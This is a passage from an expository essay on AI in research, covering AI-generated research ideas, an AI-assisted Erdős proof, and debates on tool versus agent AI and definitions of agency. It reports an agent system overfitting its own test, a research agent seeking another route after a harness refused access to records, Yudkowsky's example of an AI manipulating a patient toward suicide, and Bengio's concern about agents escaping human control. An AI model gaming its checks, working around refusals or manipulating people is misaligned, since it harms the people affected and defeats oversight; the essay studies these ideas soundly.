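The AI ideas lost more points than the human ones on all four measures, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. After the experiments, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance. The lead is statistically significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, but the more cautious calculation, based on the 43 projects, is better because four or five reviews of the same project aren't independent.

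Part of the drop may come from how the system selected its ideas. A tournament among thousands of proposals favours those that look good on paper, including some that look better than they are. The human ideas had not been through a tournament. Scores before the experiments were a poor guide to scores afterwards. The AI ideas that reviewers had found more exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting than the others afterwards.

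Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, and a current one might well produce ideas that hold up better. But more impressive-sounding ideas would not be a good reason to believe this, since the older model's ideas sounded impressive too.

### Many ideas of the same kind

Divergent thinking means producing many different answers to an open question. One test asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible, and a program scores how far apart their meanings are. Bellemare-Pepin, Jerbi and colleagues compared language models with 100,000 people on this test in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*. The best models scored higher than the average person but lower than highly creative people.

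A list of ideas can score well even if the next list repeats it. Repetition matters a lot in research, where a thousand agents with the same idea are not much more useful than one. In the 2024 study, only about 200 of the 4,000 rough ideas on a topic were distinct. No person wrote 4,000 ideas for comparison, so that figure alone doesn't show that people repeat themselves less.

A much larger comparison, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026), does include people. It started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, Chen, Zhao and Cohan identified four to eight earlier works that probably led to it. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the human and machine ideas, including its own, by the kind of gap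 each aimed to fill and the kind of method it proposed.

Connecting separate pieces of existing work was the aim of 12.1% of the human ideas, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the ideas from each model. Merging or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. People were more likely than the models to explain something, measure it, or extend a result to new cases. The gaps addressed by Gemini 3.1 Pro's ideas were the closest to those in the human ideas, but more than a third of its ideas would still have to move to another category to match the human distribution.

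The models' individual ideas were often good. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified specific obstacles about as well as the human papers did, and its proposals were slightly less formulaic. The models' weakness was the narrow range of their ideas, which a reader could not have noticed from a single proposal. The agents on alphaXiv similarly kept to slight variations on existing tests.

The task may have exaggerated the difference, though. The prompt told the models to look for gaps across the papers they were given, which encourages them to connect those papers. The human authors had no such instruction, and their ideas had also been through months of work and peer review. A fairer comparison would include the ideas people had before they chose one to pursue.

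### An Erdős problem and the usual first move

Connecting existing pieces of work can also solve a problem that specialists could not. On 13 April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro an open Erdős problem from 1966. He often tried such problems and didn't know this one's history, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

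The problem is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. Erdős gave each set a score by adding up

1 / (a × log a)

for every member a, where log is the natural logarithm. The number 2 contributes 0.72, and 100 contributes only 0.002. The primes have the highest possible score, about 1.64, as Lichtman (2022), in *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture*, proved. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every member of the set is very large, the score can't be much above 1. The lowest limit anyone had proved for such sets was about 1.399, also by Lichtman.

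Specialists had built on an argument that Erdős published in 1935, which the University of Seville's *Erdös primitive set conjecture* outlines. It can be pictured by giving each number a path, made by repeatedly removing its largest prime factor, so that 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. Each member of the primitive set is assigned all the numbers whose paths pass through it. For 6, these are 6 times each odd number, or one in twelve whole numbers. No number is assigned to two members, because if both were on its path, one would divide the other. So the members' shares add up to at most 1.

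These shares differ from the terms of Erdős's score, and converting between them raises the limit to about 1.78. With further work, Lichtman lowered it to 1.399. After the new proof, Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) explained in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* why the old approach had been so hard. Its argument also covers a broader family of sets, for which 1.78 is the correct limit, so it can't bring the limit down to 1 without some extra idea.

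The new proof in effect replaces the fixed path with a random one. From a number n, the path divides by a prime power q with probability

Λ(q) / log n

where Λ, the von Mangoldt function, equals log p if q is a power of the prime p. From 12, there are three possible steps:

| Divide by | Arrive at | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | log 2 / log 12 ≈ 0.28 |
| 4 | 3 | log 2 / log 12 ≈ 0.28 |
| 3 | 4 | log 3 / log 12 ≈ 0.44 |

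The probabilities add up to 1 because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. A random path still can't pass through two members of a primitive set, so the probabilities of its passing through each member add up to at most 1. With suitable starting numbers, the probability of passing through a large number n is almost exactly 1/(n log n), which is that number's term in Erdős's score. Converting the probabilities to the score now changes the total very little, so the score of a primitive set of large numbers is at most 1 plus a small error.

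Every specialist in prime numbers knows the von Mangoldt function, but nobody had used it on this problem. Terence Tao told Scientific American that earlier researchers had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", and he suspected a mental block. This closely resembles functional fixedness, with the von Mangoldt function in place of the box. The model found the new use without anyone listing the function as an option, so its task was harder than the teapot test.

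In Boden's terms, the proof looks mainly like a combination of known ideas, but it may also lead to a change in the conceptual space. Tao thinks of primitive sets as moments in a process in which a number grows or shrinks, and this view has already led to new questions.

### What people did with the proof

Price sent the proof to Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who saw that it was unusual and alerted experts. Lichtman told Scientific American that the model's raw text was "actually quite poor", and that an expert had to sift through it to understand its argument. He and Tao then wrote a shorter version that brought out the main idea.

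The description in terms of random paths also came from people. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), on his blog What's new, Tao explains that the AI-assisted proofs contained the important change without quite using this framework. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that the model kept to the problem's original language and made the link to probability only implicitly. *Creative solution*, from heise online, instead credits the model with proposing the description.

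The framework helped mathematicians see that the older work had used its own path without describing it as one, and let them compare the two. Alexeev and colleagues used it to settle further conjectures and to give a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem. A similar run of GPT-5.4 Pro settled one of the conjectures by itself, but for the shorter proof, people supplied the path and two of the main inequalities.

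The company Math Inc. used its own AI system to formalise a version of the first proof in Lean, which confirmed the result but did little to explain it. Tao distinguishes between generating, verifying and digesting a proof. AI made the first two very fast here, but eight people needed until 4 May, three weeks after Price's prompt, to publish an early version of a paper that puts the proof in context.

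Two of the eight have ties to OpenAI. Boris Alexeev lists the company's address as his own, and Barreto said in April that he would soon join it. The Lean proof means nobody has to take their word that the theorem is true, but it can't show how independently the model found it.

The record of the run leaves that question partly open. In the discussion on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, Tao went through the published summary of the model's reasoning. The model considered random chains early on, dropped the idea, looked for counterexamples, and then returned to chains with weights close to the old ones. The von Mangoldt function never appears in the summary. Tao thought the model had been lucky in a sense, because several similar approaches don't work. Another contributor replied that this one works for good mathematical reasons, but also suspected some luck.

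Alexeev and colleagues mention that the firm Arb Research later generated several more proofs with GPT-5.4, so the success was not an accident. But success on this problem is a poor guide to how a model does on others. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database in which earlier AI attempts on Erdős problems succeeded 1–2% of the time, mostly on the easier ones.

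### Training on existing text

One explanation for the differences between people and models is that models learn from what people have already written. Yiu and colleagues compare models to libraries and printing, which also pass on knowledge. They accept that a model can make small extensions to what it has learned, just as someone who knows that a short ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a longer ladder reaches a higher one. But they expect it to have trouble with anything much further from existing knowledge.

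The explanation fits text-davinci-003's choice of the object that people usually mention alongside a compass. It also fits Castelvecchi's report that AI systems in mathematics still mostly reuse techniques from the literature.

If models simply copied the habits of published papers, about 12% of their research ideas should connect separate pieces of work, the same share as in the papers. The actual share was four to five times as high. Something besides copying must have contributed, perhaps the prompt, or later training that rewards answers for sounding balanced and comprehensive.

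The Erdős proof is stronger evidence against a simple version of the explanation, in which a model can only continue what it has read. The literature on primitive sets had followed Erdős's opening since 1935, so such a model should have followed it too. In this case, the literature misled the people who knew it best. Like the model, they had learned from existing text, which can make either a person or a model overlook an alternative.

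Yet every part of the proof was in the literature, including the function and the general method of using chains. Training on text may limit which parts a model can use more than it limits how the model can combine them. Mathematics suits this kind of work unusually well because a new result can follow entirely from facts that people have already written down. Combining known facts won't reveal how a particular cell responds to an untested drug.

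### Feedback from the world

People act on the world and find out when they are wrong, while a language model by itself only receives text. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), an earlier version of a paper by Yiu and colleagues, describes experiments with a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when the right block or combination of blocks is placed on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks themselves. The machine and its name were invented for the test, so neither children nor models could rely on what they had heard before.

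The research-idea study also fits this explanation. The experts' ideas kept almost the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness after other people had tried them. Experts have seen their own ideas fail over many years, which may teach them to avoid proposals that only sound good. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained on accounts of many experiments, but it had no results from testing its own proposals.

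However, the models in the blicket experiments received the children's observations in words and still struggled to infer the rule, so a lack of information from the world can't fully explain their failure. The children may have benefited from choosing their own experiments, since they could test whatever they were unsure about, but the models also made poor use of the evidence they had.

Recent agents do get feedback, but it hasn't removed the problem. Agents working on the unpublished NeurIPS questions had hundreds of experimental results and still didn't start over. The Erdős proof needed no laboratory, because a mathematician can test an argument by looking for a contradiction or a counterexample, and a model can do some of this within its own reasoning.

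Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Castelvecchi in May 2026 that he was puzzled that AI had not already made big discoveries. The systems draw on more of the literature than any person knows, reason well and never get discouraged. OpenAI has since announced results that make this less puzzling, though outsiders have not confirmed all of them. Litt also pointed out that nobody knows what makes a human mathematician good, so it is hard to say what a model lacks.

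Repeating the research-idea study with two copies of the same model would test the effect of feedback directly. Both would propose ideas, but only one would see the results of its earlier proposals before making new ones. Experts would then carry out the new ideas from both. If the informed copy's scores fell much less than the other's, lack of feedback would explain much of the drop. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists using results to guide the next ideas as a problem that the original study left open.

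## What separates a tool from an agent

In engineering, an "agent" is a language model run in a loop. This definition describes how people build a system, but it doesn't establish whether the system is pursuing a goal or whether a program that only answered questions could do the same research.

### A program that only makes suggestions

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed a charity concerned with the dangers of AI far more intelligent than people. The institute expected such an AI to have a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, and to act to get the highest score it could. Karnofsky objected that a very intelligent program needn't act at all.

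His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described this kind of program, which he called a tool, as a set of two instructions:

1. Calculate which action would give the highest value of some quantity, using the existing data.
2. Display that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives.

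An agent has the same first instruction, but its second is to carry out the action. If a town asks for the timetable that gets the most pupils to school on time, a tool shows the timetable to an official, while an agent sends it to the drivers. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate choosing an action from carrying it out, and so can have the program display its choice instead. He also saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive anyone, since neither of its instructions rewards it for getting its suggestion accepted.

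Research requires gathering data, which seems to be a problem for this proposal. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its data as fixed and, if more data would help, displays what to collect and why. People could also approve a few safe ways of fetching data, and stop reviewing particular steps once those had worked reliably. The harness in the bus-line run already does some of this, since the analyst had approved web search beforehand and nobody reviewed the individual queries.

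### What the display step hides

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, thought the word "display" hid most of the difficulty. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) pointed out that a person can tell whether a suggested route is sensible by looking at it. But if a program displays a DNA sequence for a protein that supposedly cures cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence.

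An obvious remedy is to have the program prefer plans that people will understand and believe, but it would then choose its words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky adapted an example from a commenter to show how dangerous this could be. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts his reaction to each possible answer and tells him that he will certainly die soon. He takes his own life, and the program counts this as getting rid of the disease at no cost.

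This example doesn't refute Karnofsky's version, in which the program never scores the reader's reaction. It is more relevant to current chatbots, because developers train them partly on how people rate their answers. So a chatbot that only displays text may still not be the harmless tool that Karnofsky had in mind.

Answers have turned out to be harder to check in some fields than in others. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 that nobody fully understands are the kind of displayed answer that worried Yudkowsky, but Lean can check them line by line. Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so someone has to make the protein and test it.

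Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally makes suggestions. A car's stability control doesn't ask the driver before braking a wheel, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. In such cases, the drawbacks of requiring a person's approval outweigh the benefits.

The writer Gwern Branwen built on this in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He gave two reasons why people who start with tools will be pushed towards agents. Agents have an economic advantage, because a system that acts by itself is faster and cheaper than one that waits for approval. He argued that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data, decide how long to think about a problem, and look things up or run software when it needs to will learn more than one that has to work with whatever people give it.

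### Does choosing the data give better results?

Branwen's claim about learning is easy to test on a simple research problem. Suppose a catalyst stops working at some temperature between 0 and 128 °C, and a chemist can afford seven experiments. If she fixes all seven temperatures beforehand, the best she can do is space them evenly, which locates the limit to within 128/8 = 16 degrees. If she sees each result before choosing the next temperature, she can halve the range every time:

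128 / 2⁷ = 1 degree

She would need 127 experiments to match this if she fixed the temperatures in advance. Real measurements are noisier, but the advantage can still be large. In the 2004 experiment by Ross King's group, the robot's way of choosing yeast experiments cost a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

So the premise is right in cases like these, but it doesn't follow that the system has to act. A program could display "try 64 degrees", wait for the chemist to type in the result, and then display the next temperature. It would need the same seven experiments. The benefit comes from choosing each experiment based on earlier results, which Karnofsky's tool can do as long as somebody carries out its suggestions.

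Approving an agent's work takes a person's time, and how much depends on how the work is organised. In the experiment by Miao, Pritchard and Zou on agents with opposing beliefs, an agent fitted 100 statistical models in about 15 minutes. If a person took 30 seconds to approve each model, that would add 50 minutes. But the agents worked in ten rounds of ten models, so approving one round at a time might add only five minutes. The chemists who worked with Google and Molecule.one could adjust a single plan covering 384 reactions. Approval adds relatively little time when experiments are slow and come in batches, but it is unworkable for a system like AlphaEvolve, which tries thousands of small changes to a program.

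Freedom to choose can also make results worse. The agents with opposing beliefs reached more divergent conclusions as they chose further analyses, and the agents in the Station system settled on a change that helped far more on their own test than on new examples. In the catalyst example, by contrast, every result narrows the range, and the agent gains nothing by preferring one answer. An agent that can choose both what to try and what counts as success has more ways to mislead itself when it also chooses its own data.

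Branwen's economic reason looks stronger than his reason about intelligence, at least for research. Developers built harnesses around models that had only produced text, and speed is a major reason people use them. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculating from acting. A harness can either run a tool call or show it to the user, though most research agents run it.

### Predicting a system by its goals

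Neither side in this debate defined "agent" very precisely. Karnofsky's test was whether a program carries out the action it chooses. That test would count a trading program as an agent, and arguably a mousetrap too. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define what it means for a system to pursue a goal.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett started from how people predict things. We use physics to predict where a falling stone will land, and we predict what an alarm clock will do from what its designer built it to do. For some systems, it works better to take what Dennett called the intentional stance, in which we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Under his definition, a system is an agent if this method predicts its behaviour well, and it needs nothing more to count as having beliefs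 and desires.

But anyone can invent a desire to fit any behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that if we say the stone wants to reach the ground, we also have to explain why it follows a parabola when thrown, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly.

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They consider two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A "device" follows a rule that links each input to an output, such as "turn left at a wall". An "agent" chooses whatever best serves some goal, with occasional mistakes. If the two kinds are equally likely at the start, then by Bayes' rule

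P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + R)

where G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the possible goals, and R is its probability averaged over all the possible rules.

Their test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Suppose it goes round a wall and reaches the red balloon by the shortest path. If these moves have a probability of 0.03 under the goal explanation and 0.01 under the rule explanation (invented figures), the probability that the triangle is an agent is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. The goal explanation has an advantage because there are only four possible goals, one for each balloon, but 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) possible rules for how the triangle might react to what is in front of it.

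The answer therefore depends on which goals and rules the observer considers and how likely each seemed beforehand. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe their definition as relative to the observer.

### Adapting to different effects

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe will stop the water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue that we can mistake luck for purpose if we look only at what a system does.

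Under their definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. It must be able to find out about the change, by being told or through repeated trials.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time, and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

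0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice will set off to the left, away from where the cheese usually is. Since it has changed its behaviour to suit the new effects of its actions, it is an agent.

Many game-playing programs learn a policy by trial and error, and then their developers freeze it. The frozen policy generally isn't an agent by itself, because it would keep making the same moves even if their effects changed. The policy and its training process together are an agent, because training with the changed effects would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple systems get much of their directedness from whatever created them.

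### Measuring a goal against chance

The definition based on adaptation gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. The idea comes from Dennett. If knowing the goal makes the choices much easier to predict, the system is strongly directed towards it.

To predict anything from a goal, one has to assume how competent the system is. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence from perfect to random, and beyond that to reliably choosing the worst option. At each level, they assume the system is otherwise as random as possible. They then keep whichever level predicts the actual choices best. For a single choice, their measure is

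MEG = average of [log(predicted probability of the option chosen) − log(1 / number of options)]

where MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two datasets, one of them better for its task, and picks the better one 90% of the time. Give the better dataset a utility of +1 and the other −1. A number β stands for competence, and the predicted probability of picking the better one is

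e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

This equals 0.9 when β = log 3, or about 1.10, and that value of β predicts the choices best. With logarithms to base 2, so that the answer comes out in bits, we get

0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.5 = −0.47 + 1 = 0.53 bits

A system that picks the better dataset half the time does no better than guessing and scores zero. In the paper's example, a system that picks correctly 80% of the time scores 0.19, using natural logarithms. Dividing by log 2 (0.69) converts the score to bits.

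| Picks the better option | Natural units | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.53 |

In the last row, oddly, a system that picks the worse option 90% of the time scores as high as one that picks the better option equally often, because such consistent failure is also unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than chance, though they leave this out of their main definition.

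The score also depends on how hard the goal is. In a test on a small grid, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area from one square to several. Optimal policies still reached the goal, but their scores for it fell, because reaching an easy goal is little evidence that a policy is pursuing it. Larger problems also allow higher scores. Ten separate two-way choices can give up to 10 bits, so ranking a thermostat and a chess program by their total scores would be a mistake.

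A more serious weakness is that someone has to choose which outcome to measure. If the chosen outcome is the system's own actions, any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider it uninformative to measure how strongly a language model is directed towards the text it writes. A system could also get a misleadingly low score because it is pursuing something nobody thought to measure.

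### Five systems

The table applies these tests to a thermostat, a statistics package, a chess program that plays from a frozen network, a chatbot answering one question without tools, and a research agent like the one in the bus-line run. We applied the definitions ourselves for most of the entries, so some are open to argument.

| System | Acts without approval? | Do beliefs and desires predict it well? | Is a goal a better explanation than a rule? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Does a goal predict it better than chance? |
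|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Just about | About equal | No | Yes, room temperature |
| Statistics package | No | They add little | About equal | No | Yes, a close fit to the data |
| Chess program | Yes, if it plays its own moves | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, winning |
| Chatbot, one question | No | Yes | Probably | Sometimes, if told | Yes, correct answers |
| Research agent | Yes | Yes | Probably | Often | Yes, but it depends on the goal |

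Orseau and colleagues find it about as simple to say that a thermostat follows the rule "heat if it is too cold" as to say that it has the goal of keeping the room near a set temperature. Kenton and colleagues would count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder, but its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring.

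The statistics package is harder to classify than it looks. Asked to fit a straight line, it finds the line with the smallest total of squared errors. Assuming that it wants small squared errors predicts its output perfectly, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure would give it the highest possible score for that goal, yet few people would call it an agent. The package also can't pursue anything outside the calculation. Its choice of line doesn't affect attendance at the schools, for example, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect.

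The definitions disagree most about the chess program. Nobody could predict its moves by hand from the huge list of numbers in its network, but you can predict a good deal by assuming that it is trying to win. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about the part of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that picks moves without looking ahead. But if the rules changed so that the player who gets checkmated wins, a frozen network would keep trying to give checkmate and would lose every game. So the program is clearly an agent under one definition, but under another it isn't one unless its training is included.

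A chatbot's numbers are frozen too, but people can tell it things. Suppose a user writes that a faulty program will swap "yes" and "no" in its answer before anyone reads it, and then asks whether 7 is prime. A capable chatbot may well answer "no", so that the reader sees "yes". It has then adapted to a change in the effect of its answer, though its numbers haven't changed. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because it is so easy to tell them about such a change, and it would be odd not to apply the same test to a chatbot. By Karnofsky's test, however, the chatbot is plainly a tool, because it only displays an answer.

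For a research agent, the interesting disagreement is over which goal to attribute to it. In the shadow evaluation, agents wrote papers on two unpublished research questions. The goal of producing a finished manuscript predicts their behaviour well. The goal of getting a paper accepted predicts it less well, since both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. But a system that is bad at achieving a goal can make choices much like those of a system without that goal.

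These goals are hard to tell apart for a mathematical reason. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices can affect an outcome only through an intermediate result, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the outcome. An agent's choices affect acceptance only through the manuscript, so we would see a high score for the manuscript whether the agent was pursuing acceptance or just a document. This also matters for whether an agent's goals can be its own.

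### Where the system ends

Several of these verdicts changed depending on what we counted as part of the system. The thermostat, for example, wasn't an agent until we included its designers. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable, because we can't judge whether a system is an agent without first making choices that the system itself doesn't determine.

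They start from a definition with four conditions. The system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its actions to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues then argue that each condition requires a choice by the observer:

- The boundary can go in several places. They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr of a person holding a stick, which could be part of the person or part of the surroundings.
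- The source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. MacDermott and colleagues found a striking case of this. Kenton and colleagues' method detects an agent in one diagram of a mouse looking for cheese and no agent in another, although the two diagrams describe the same causes.
- A goal depends on which goals count as meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C perfectly achieves the goal of setting it to 20 °C.
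- Adaptation depends on which changes count. A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, which could be adaptation, but it never changes as a rule.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these choices a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they acknowledge that it lacks a formal proof and an exact mathematical definition of a frame.

The bus-line run shows how much the boundary matters. If we draw it around the model alone, it contains only a fixed function that maps text to probabilities and has no memory. When the harness reported that the pupils' records were off limits, the function received a longer text and computed new probabilities from it, as it does with any text.

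If the harness counts as part of the system, then the system requested a file, was refused, and looked for another way to answer the question. Described this way, it has a memory, acts on things outside itself, and changed its plan because an action failed. It meets the condition of adaptation far more easily, although the model is the same in both descriptions.

We could also count the analyst as part of the system. The question about buses and the decision about paying for a second line would then come from inside the system instead of outside it. When some people say an AI made a discovery and others say a research team made it with AI, they are sometimes describing the same work but drawing the system's boundary differently.

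The best place to draw the boundary depends on what we want to find out, just as the choice to measure a passenger's speed against the train or the ground depends on what the figure is for. To find out what a system could download or delete, we have to include the harness, because it holds the permissions. To compare two models, it makes more sense to give them the same harness and draw the boundary around each model. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive power could be one criterion.

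This also means that "Is this model a tool or an agent?" is often a badly posed question, because a company can offer the same model in a chat window and in a harness that runs code. Anyone assessing the model's abilities or dangers needs to know what it is connected to.

### A scientist that doesn't act

The most ambitious recent proposal for a tool is Scientist AI, a system that would do science. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* because they fear that very capable agents could escape human control. They would train it only to explain observations and estimate how likely its explanations are, whereas companies train agents to achieve goals.

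It would have two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data. An inference machine answers questions by consulting those theories, giving more weight to the likelier ones:

P(answer) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory)

Suppose there are two theories of the rise in attendance at schools near the bus line. On one, the line helps pupils get to school. On the other, different children have enrolled. If the theories have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and they predict a similar rise in the next town with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, the system reports

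0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

It doesn't pick the likelier theory and argue for it, so its answer keeps the uncertainty.

Bengio and colleagues also want to prevent the system from influencing the events it predicts. A forecast that one candidate will win an election could help that candidate win. If training rewarded accurate forecasts whatever their effects, a system could learn to make predictions that come true because it made them. One of their remedies is to have the system predict what would happen if it didn't exist, or if nobody saw its answer. Another is to fix the training objective so that it doesn't depend on interaction with the real world.

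If these measures worked, Scientist AI would give the same answer regardless of that answer's effects. Kenton and colleagues define an agent in almost exactly the opposite way, as a system that changes its behaviour when its actions have different effects. Scientist AI could still be an agent by Dennett's definition, because assuming that it wants to answer accurately would predict its behaviour very well. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because Bengio and colleagues are worried about systems that steer the world, and their proposal is aimed at that danger.

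Bengio and colleagues describe a research plan, not a finished system, so it is unclear whether the measures would work. They expect the system to become more accurate and safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computing would bring the system closer to it. They present their case without equations, and Yudkowsky complained in 2012 that tools sound simple in English but become difficult once someone writes down the mathematics. They do directly address several of the problems he raised, including answers that affect the reader and answers that people can't check. To check an answer, a user could ask Scientist AI to justify any step of its reasoning in more detail.

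Such a system could do some research, since not all research requires action outside the computer. Liam Price got the proof about primitive sets from GPT-5.4 Pro by asking a single question, which is strong evidence that a program can reach a new conclusion by displaying text. Along the way, the model tried an approach, dropped it and came back to it. That looks like a series of choices, but they affected only the model's own reasoning.

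Experimental science needs someone to act. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can still design the experiments, by turning its predictions into a choice of what to test. A standard way to do this is to prefer the experiment that is expected to remove the most uncertainty. Suppose the two theories about attendance are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. Another year of school averages might look the same on both theories, so it would remove none. The restricted records of individual pupils would show whether the same children were coming more often. If that result has a probability of 0.9 on one theory and 0.1 on the other, the records would on average remove

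1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.53 bits

Scientist AI could therefore show that the pupil records are worth applying for, but a person would send the application. Mark Humphries did the equivalent when he ordered the microfilm of a diary he had learned about from GPT-6.2 Astra.

This arrangement keeps most of the benefit of choosing experiments well, but the people in it limit its speed. To work faster, a laboratory could write a short program that sends the top-ranked experiment straight to its robots and feeds the results back to Scientist AI. The laboratory would then have built an agent around Scientist AI without changing Scientist AI itself, by switching Karnofsky's second instruction from "display" to "carry out".

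## Whether an agent's goals can be its own

A laboratory could turn Scientist AI into an agent with one short program, but the laboratory would still choose what that agent worked on. A sceptic can make a similar point about every research agent:

1. A goal is someone's own only if nobody else set it.
2. A research agent's goals come from its prompt and its training, which other people control.
3. Therefore, none of a research agent's goals are its own.

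The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But requiring that nobody else set the goal is too strict, and a research agent's goals don't all come from its prompt and training in the same way.

Many human goals would fail the same requirement. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar. Parents who want a concert pianist may start their daughter on the piano at four, and at thirty she may want nothing more than to play well. Most people would call that ambition hers, although her parents set it deliberately. The requirement could exempt goals that come from evolution, since evolution intends nothing, but the pianist's ambition would still fail it.

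If the pianist's ambition is her own, something other than its origin must make it hers. It might be hers because of what she learned from playing, because it persists, because she approves of it, or because she has something at stake.

### A history of learning

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats autonomy as a matter of degree. An ordinary chatbot has very little, because it does nothing until someone prompts it. A system has much more if it learns about the world and develops new goals that its designer did not deliberately supply. Cats do this when they acquire new preferences during their lives. Dung accepts that either evolution or an engineer could produce such a system, so being artificial doesn't rule out this degree of autonomy.

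The American philosopher Fred Dretske held that agency requires learning. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) illustrates his theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. Pecking brings food, so the bird comes to peck whenever it is in that state. For Dretske, the pecking is then the bird's own action. A thermostat also has an internal state that occurs when it is cold and switches on the heating, but its designer made that connection.

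Dretske concluded in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already written about computer networks that learn.

Butlin also thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels photographs, learned to answer "panda" when its internal state matched pictures of pandas, but it doesn't pursue anything. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning the system learns to do things because of what they make possible later.

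Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, can have this property. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After an action, it moves the estimate in the direction of

R + γ × Q(best next action) − Q(action just taken)

where R is the immediate reward and γ is a number, usually below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a program is learning to do studies like the one about the bus line. Applying for the pupils' records brings no immediate reward, so R = 0. But once it has the records, its best next action has an estimated value of 10. If γ is 0.9 and the current estimate for applying is 2, the expression gives

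0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7

and the program raises its estimate for applying. After enough repetitions it will apply for records in such situations, though nobody told it to.

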